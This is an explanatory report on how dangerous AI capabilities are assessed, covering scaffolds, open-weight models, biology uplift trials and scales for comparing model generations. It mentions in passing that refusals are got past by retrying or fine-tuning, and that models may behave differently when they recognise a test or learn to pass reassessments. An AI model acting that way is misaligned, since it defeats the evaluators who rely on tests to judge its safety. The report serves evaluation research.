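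Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best training methods but fairly simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that better scaffolds might improve the model's performance. Their result is therefore strong evidence about what an attacker could have done in 2025, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with the same weights and the scaffolds of late 2026.

### Help from other models

A newer model can also make an older one more capable. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the scaffolds of other models, whose weights stayed the same. Success rates rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by 14.5% on average. The largest gain was 44%, for the small model Qwen3.5-9B on simulated household tasks.

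*Reinforcement Building* (2026) used a similar method for defensive security, with an AI agent that studied failed attempts and edited the scaffold. Success rates rose by 10.6 to 36.1 points on tests the agent had not used for its edits. Each model gained most from the scaffold built for it. Testers who use one scaffold for every model can compare them more fairly, but they probably miss some of what each model can do.

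### Which "model" did the testers assess?

An assessment may describe any of these:

- **The weights:** what the model can do when testers remove its refusals and elicit its full ability.
- **The product:** what users get with the refusals, filters and monitoring in place.
- **Adversarial use:** what a skilled attacker with particular resources can get, by evading the safeguards, adding tools or fine-tuning.

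A model can pass an assessment as released but fail it after an attacker modifies it. In one test, OpenAI gave gpt-oss long-form questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while a fine-tuned version scored above the experts. If a developer treated the experts' score as the danger threshold, only the released model would pass.

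OpenAI based its decision on more than this test. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols and generally weaker than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model remained below the company's High threshold even after this fine-tuning.

People testing a product may not know which model is answering. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Testers who asked Fable 5 dangerous biology questions would therefore partly be measuring Opus 4.8. They would learn something about the product, but little about the weights that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

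Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe enough to offer through a company's own servers, but not to release for download. Both results can go out of date, and the result with safeguards can do so whenever someone finds a new way around them. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested models both ways.

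A model's name also doesn't always identify the weights the testers used. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer one. It found the newer version was better at hacking and was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. For an assessment to be useful later, testers have to record the exact version, scaffold, token budget and safeguards.

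### Why released weights are the hardest case

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. If testers find a new danger in a closed model, its developer can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. A verdict that an open-weight model is safe therefore has to stay true whatever methods people invent while copies remain in use.

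Refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. Attackers can also remove refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning.

Deleting the ability itself would be better, but it is difficult. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a method that developers could apply after a test had revealed a dangerous ability, that would withstand attempts to restore the ability, and that would leave useful skills intact. It tested methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and none met all three requirements.

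In an experiment described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeping dangerous material out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning it through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a model trained this way could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answers. A search tool could therefore undo part of the protection without changing the weights.

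### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, usually trailing them by some months. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks and one nearly seven months older on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the gap for hacking and for general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found a larger gap on tests with private questions than on those with public ones.

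| Source | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private tests | 8–10 |

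The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. But they suggest that a dangerous ability found in a leading closed model will probably reach open-weight models within a year. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, comparable open-weight models would appear between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that the lag might not hold for such large jumps.

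By late October, an open-weight model could already do serious damage. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This shows why defenders need the warning, though it doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

The warning is only useful if assessors test the closed model without its safeguards. Assessors can't tell from a closed product's refusals what an open-weight model of similar ability will do once someone has removed its own. The real lag may also be shorter than AISI reported, because AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance.

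### Models that learn while people use them

Today's leading models generally keep the same weights between updates. A chatbot remembers a user's name by looking up stored text, which its developer can delete, not by changing its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) considers what would happen if models instead adjusted their weights continually during use. It judged that leading models were still some way from doing this at scale.

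A model that keeps learning from its conversations after release could become more dangerous without anyone intending it. A coding assistant might learn how to exploit software flaws from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It might also learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. A test done before release would then describe only the model as it was first released.

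Testing more often would help, but the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result would not necessarily show how the model treats ordinary users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a model learns and reassessing it once it has changed by a set amount from the tested version, though it acknowledges that nobody has fully developed these ideas. A developer could instead hold back each batch of learned changes until testers had checked it, but the model would then improve only as fast as the testers could work.

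## What is a slow study worth once newer models are out?

Uplift studies need people to do the work, so they take far longer than running a model through a test. Biology has several such studies, and the most realistic has also been the slowest.

The early studies were paper exercises. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a research institute, asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots that RAND did not name. Compared with the internet-only plans, plans made with one chatbot scored slightly lower and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbots' refusals also hindered participants.

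OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and again neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, and with groups this small they could have missed a moderate benefit even from those models.

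### Novices in a laboratory

Planning on paper leaves out the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the 153-participant trial that Musheno cites. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first took a short course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

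The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. For each task they got a goal but no protocol, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). People with access were 0.79 times as likely to complete all three tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

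Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the group with models usually did better on individual tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning, or assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
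| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was significant across all participants. The difference in cell culture came close to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

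The result surprised most specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. The median prediction was that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. The trial is strong evidence against a success rate anywhere near 27%. But the predictions also implied that models would slightly more than double people's chances of finishing, and a doubling is still within the trial's confidence interval.

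The interval is wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which called for about 75 people in each group. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, by their planning formula.

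### Eight months of new models

Hong and colleagues published their trial on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the first session and six months after the last. One of the trial's organisers wrote, in lessons published by METR (2026), that four leading models came out while it was running. Participants with access to models got GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last 5. By the time Hong and colleagues published, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

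Six days later, Anthropic (2026) described the problem while announcing a new version of its safety policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had supported a wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but it found the results of such studies ambiguous, especially because "more powerful models are available by the time they're completed".

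### The same year's models on computer tasks

Another study of novices, using models of about the same age, found a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is mainly by researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks that can be done at a computer. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without. The other 47 could program and typically did one longer task each, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks.

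Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, above the experts' average.

The results probably differ mainly because the studies tested different kinds of work. The laboratory trial required steady hands and a sterile bench, which people don't need to answer questions about virology. The trial also counted participants as successful only if they completed three difficult tasks in eight weeks, so someone whom the models helped a great deal with two of them still counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate answers, which reveals smaller gains.

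Chance may also explain part of the gap. If novices start from 5% accuracy, the lower end of the interval that Zhang and colleagues report would make them about 2.4 times as likely to answer correctly. The laboratory trial could not rule out an effect of that size.

How much a model appears to help also depends on what the control group is given. On one of the eight task sets, Long-Form Virology, novices did about as well without models (0.582) as with them (0.534). Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on, so the models could not help by finding it. Some model refusals and a missing section of the instructions also affected the results on this set.

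### Models that do better alone

On most task sets with comparison data, the best model working alone beat novices who used models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 0.49 and assisted novices scored 0.25. The novices had good answers available but often did not get them from the models, or did not trust them. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

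Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Assisted novices scored 0.278 on it, and the best model scored 0.211. The exception is weak because the models had to answer from a single prompt and a few participants found the questions posted online.

An uplift study therefore measures a person and a model together, and the person may limit the result more than the model does. Uplift can rise without a new model, as people learn what to ask or as someone builds software that prompts the model for them. But more use alone is not enough. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, but those who uploaded more images, or used the models more, were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

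When a model can do a task from start to finish on a computer, testing the model alone is quicker and more cautious than running an uplift study. For laboratory work, testing the model alone can't replace an uplift study as long as a person has to do the work.

### What still holds for newer models

Anthropic's remark is a reason to disregard the size of the effect found in a slow study once newer models are out, but not the whole study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. Neither the 0.79 nor the 4.16 is an estimate for a model released in late 2026.

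The two findings don't go out of date at the same rate, though. Zhang and colleagues showed that models could help novices, and more capable models will probably still do so. Hong and colleagues did not find a benefit, which is closer to a claim that models can't help. How long their result stays valid depends on why the models did not help.

One explanation is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. Improving the written advice would not help much with that, so the result would hold for several generations of models. The other explanation is that the advice was wrong, in which case the result could be out of date as soon as the next model is released.

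Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's transcripts and notebooks to find out. They looked at the cloning task, where participants had to choose from 17 pieces of DNA and pick a method for joining them before doing any bench work. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the participants with models requested the correct pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

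Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the 2025 models were much worse at handling badly written prompts. If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a correct design, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the people who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with.

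Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design did not finish. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is nevertheless a weak defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial can't settle this, because its participants had only eight weeks to learn those skills and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

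The steps where people get stuck seem to change more slowly than the size of the effect. People got stuck on cloning in 2025, and models still can't plan it reliably. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of complete cloning designs, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It left 14 of 50 protocol-writing tasks unsolved after ten attempts at each. Models made errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for but a novice probably would not. Models rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge.

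The control group's success rate also remains useful after new models come out. Before the trial, specialists disagreed widely about what untrained people could do with the internet alone. The median virologist predicted that 30% would finish, and 6.6% did. Knowing the actual rate helps anyone planning another trial choose its size and tasks. The figure will slowly become less relevant, because search engines now offer AI answers, which Active Site had to block, and most people no longer use an internet without AI.

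The trial also showed that a model can score well on a question set without clearly helping people in a laboratory. One of the models that participants used, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet access to it and other models had no clear effect on whether participants finished the core tasks. A single trial can't show how much human results improve as scores rise. That would require comparing several generations of models on one scale.

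Parry and colleagues asked forecasters in advance what the next trial's results would mean, which makes those results easier to interpret and harder to explain away. After learning the 2025 outcome, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026. If 25% finished instead, with 5% in the internet group, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

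### Designs that age better

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The organiser who wrote about it for METR says most of that was fixed cost, and considers it straightforward to add another model once a team has recruited participants. Several models can then share one control group, so testing three models takes four groups of people instead of the six needed to test them separately. RAND used a shared control group on a small scale when it compared two chatbots with the internet.

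The saving is smaller than it seems if success is rare, because each group still has to be large enough to show a difference. At 350 people per group, four groups would need 1,400 people. Spreading the original 153 participants over more models would have made the estimates even less precise.

A trial could also recruit new groups of people as new models come out, much as some medical trials add new drugs while they run. The organiser suggests this kind of "continuous" trial. Neither of the 2025 studies recruited new groups this way. Both gave new models partway through to people who were already using other models, so nobody can separate the effect of the new ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4 after it arrived.

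A continuous trial would need to recruit new controls alongside each new group, because the internet and people's habits also change. Keeping controls away from AI is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that control participants can use commercial AI tools after hours. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

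Splitting a long task into short ones helps when few participants complete the whole task. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without them succeeded. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend also making the segments independent, so that participants who fail one can still attempt the next and everyone provides evidence about every segment.

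After a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should aim to explain how models help instead of seeking statistical significance. In the pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. Explanations last longer than effect sizes, but a developer deciding on safeguards still needs to know roughly how large the effect is.

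Details about a particular product went out of date fastest. While designing the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version they used in the final study no longer seemed to do this.

Some segments need no human participants. For example, testers can give the problem of choosing DNA fragments to each new model on the day it comes out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 short tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data, and compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers would still need occasional trials with people to learn which of these short tasks matter for the whole job.

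Multiplying the success rates for the parts of a job doesn't reliably give the success rate for the whole job. In the internet group, 12% of participants produced virus and 18% completed the cloning. If those successes were independent, at most about 2% would have completed all three core tasks, but 6.6% did. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, which researchers couldn't see if they tested each part separately with different participants.

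The organiser proposes running a full trial about twice a year and using it to check the quick tests that developers run for every release. Between trials, there would be some months in which a model might be more dangerous than its quick tests suggest. That may be tolerable if the developer has already built safeguards that it can tighten afterwards. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them.

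### Too little time before release

Tests before a release cover the newest model, but outside evaluators often have too little time to find out what it can do. They had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

In one to three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompts, run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a run that failed. Those kinds of elicitation can change a verdict, so a short test is most likely to err by missing a dangerous ability.

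Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That is four weeks, or half the average time between OpenAI's numbered versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. If the developer keeps changing the model during those weeks, the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

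Small uplift studies can fit into a release schedule. Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and the results contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

A laboratory trial like Active Site's would not fit even into the EU's 20 days, because its sessions alone took twice as long. Such trials have to use models that are already public, and developers may withdraw those models before the work is finished. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider it important for evaluators to keep access to a model after its developer replaces it. Without that access, nobody could repeat the study or compare the old model with a new one in the same trial.

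## How can results from different generations be put on one scale?

The most direct way to compare an old model with a new one is to give both the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

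That result is easy to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. But it covers one task and two models released within the same year. The method needs a task that is neither too easy nor too hard for either model, and there may be no such task for models several generations apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense.

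### Why raw scores cannot be chained

Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test, A, and a new model scores 73% on a hard test, B. The new model is clearly better, but the two scores don't show how much better. Adding up gains doesn't help either, because ten points on A and ten points on B are different amounts of progress unless the tests happen to have the same spread of difficulty. A model that already scores 95% on A can also gain only five more points, however much it improves.

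Exam boards have the same problem, because each year's pupils sit a different paper. They can repeat some of last year's questions in this year's paper, or have one group of pupils sit both. The board can then use the overlap to work out how much harder one paper is than the other, and adjust the marks. Much of this work uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together.

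AI testers have an advantage over exam boards because they can give a model with fixed weights as many tests as they like without it learning from them, as a pupil would. But repeating questions is riskier with AI, because public questions can end up in training data.

### A worked example

Ho and colleagues describe a model's expected score on a test with one formula:

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

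- C is the model's ability.
- D is the test's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- a is the slope, which is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low slope.

Turned round, the formula gives ability from a score s: C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of test A at 0. Three models are then enough to link the tests:

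1. The old model scores 73% on A. ln(0.73 / 0.27) is 0.99, so its ability is about 1.0.
2. A middle model scores 95% on A, which gives it an ability of 2.94.
3. The middle model also takes B and scores 49%. That is just under half, so B's difficulty is just above the model's ability, at 2.98.
4. The new model scores 73% on B. Its ability is 2.98 + 0.99, or about 4.0.

The old and new models never took the same test, but they are now three units apart on one scale. Testers can check this result by giving each model the test it hasn't taken. If the formula is right, the old model should score about 12% on B and the new one about 98% on A.

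The weak point in this estimate is the middle model's score of 95%. If its true score were 97%, its ability would be 3.48. The difficulty of B and the new model's ability would then both rise by about half a unit, putting the new model at 4.5. On a test with 120 questions, chance alone would often cause an error of two percentage points at that level. At 73%, the same error would change the ability by only 0.1.

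Faulty marking can distort the results more. If the answer key for A is wrong on 3% of the questions, a perfect model scores 97%, so the middle model's 95% is close to the maximum. The middle model's ability would then be about 3.9, and the new model's about 4.9.

The result also depends on B's slope. If it were really 2, the new model's ability would be 3.5, and testers couldn't discover this from a single middle model. They therefore need several linking models, preferably ones that score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests. This means they have to start using a new test while the old one can still distinguish between the best models.

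### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI's capability index gives each model a single score. To develop the method behind it, Ho and colleagues, with funding from Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test, but they overlap enough to link the models and tests. Models with results on three tests or fewer were left out. A computer then adjusted each model's ability and each test's difficulty and slope until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores.

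Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the unit size by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. Epoch publishes a rescaled version, in which the same two models score 130 and 150.

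One way to check the index is to see whether it predicts something it was not built from. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that also had a METR time horizon to fit a conversion between the two measures, and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single tests. Converting GPT-5's index score gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's estimates of 138 and 214 minutes from two versions of its tasks. A small error of 0.1 in the index changes the converted time horizon by about 45%.

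The index is least reliable for the newest tests, because almost every model scores near zero on them at first, and such a score shows that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests. Many of the scores they used also come from other organisations, which used different scaffolds for different models.

The index is also limited by its use of average scores instead of results on individual questions, which many testers don't publish. Splitting one test into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

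Ho and colleagues also tried using the index as an alarm for sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula, but gets the difficulty of each task from people. In METR's version, the chance that a model completes a task is:

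P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. If ln h is the model's ability and ln t is the task's difficulty, this is the formula behind Epoch's index. Epoch estimates difficulty from how well models do, while METR estimates it from human working time. METR can therefore fit each model separately, and it can add a new task without an older model to link it to the rest, provided it has a reliable measure of how long the task takes a skilled person.

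To get those times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR finds the h and β that best fit that model's successes and failures. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives each task in a large group of variants less weight.

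The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, so its β was about 0.6. This curve is so shallow that the model's predicted success rate is still 30% on tasks that take a person 48 hours. But none of METR's tasks at the time took more than 30 hours, so no results tested that prediction.

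A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks, old models

When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn some, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed a different scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR's long trend line therefore joins new estimates for recent models to old estimates for the earliest ones.

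METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have confused the comparison. So it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new software. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, but all five estimates stayed within their original margins of error. METR concluded that the new tasks and chance explained most of the changes in its estimates.

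The expansion narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. For Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval had been 4.4 times the estimate, and it fell to 2.3 times. METR listed these seven models under both versions:

| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon with 228 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
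| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |

All seven models kept their order, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and about 59 times on the new ones. It is therefore much safer to claim that one model is better than another than to claim how many times better it is.

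The larger suite did not last long. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's second suite, which contains longer, more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

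### Corrections to the curve

An estimate can also change when the model and the tasks stay the same. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon look longer. Removing the penalty cut the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

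If a company had set a capability threshold at 10 hours, that correction could have moved a model from above the threshold to below it without any change in what the model could do.

The estimates are sensitive partly because the formula assumes that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and a few such failures flatten the curve fitted to all the data. METR showed this effect by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

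Other reasonable choices also make a difference:

| Change in method | Effect on 50% time horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | METR |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 | METR |
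| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |

The last two rows concern errors in the human times, which bias the horizons in opposite directions. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be too long than too short, so they tend to exaggerate the horizons of the best models. But METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

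The drop for private tasks looks the most worrying at first, because it could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of public research tasks that involve improving a program or model, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the ones behind the drop. METR thinks the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can move one model's result. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

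### What is a unit worth?

Critics of these scales object that test results can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, because the distances come from the formula. For instance, replacing C with h = e^C in the formula for Epoch's index, and rewriting the equation to match, would give exactly the same predicted scores, so the results can't show which scale is right. Yet a model series that rises steadily on the C scale rises exponentially on the h scale.

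Human time isn't an even measure of difficulty for AI, even though it looks like a more natural unit. Fithian found this for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. A flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI was better than the standard method at predicting results it had not been fitted to. Fithian doesn't propose abandoning time horizons, but recommends publishing each one with plots that show how well the curve fits.

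Ho and colleagues suggest expressing differences between models in terms of the gap between two familiar ones. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on their scale, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. They admit that people's impressions of such jumps are vague and that it is hard to say what a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

Many safety decisions only require knowing which model is more capable. If testers have already shown that one model can give dangerous help, the developer mainly needs to know whether the next model is at least as capable in that field. Running both on the same tests can show this, whatever the units of the scores mean. The units matter when the developer wants to measure the safety margin, which is how far a model's capability is below a threshold.

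Naam compared projected time horizons with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the projections far longer. The projections came from converting Epoch's index into METR's time horizons, so errors in the conversion may explain part of the gap. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, so a fixed correction factor worked out in June would have been wrong by October.

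### General ability and particular dangers

A model's general score doesn't show how dangerous it is in a particular field. Ho and colleagues say the 38 tests behind their single-number index probably lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. The index also misses some differences in ordinary skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

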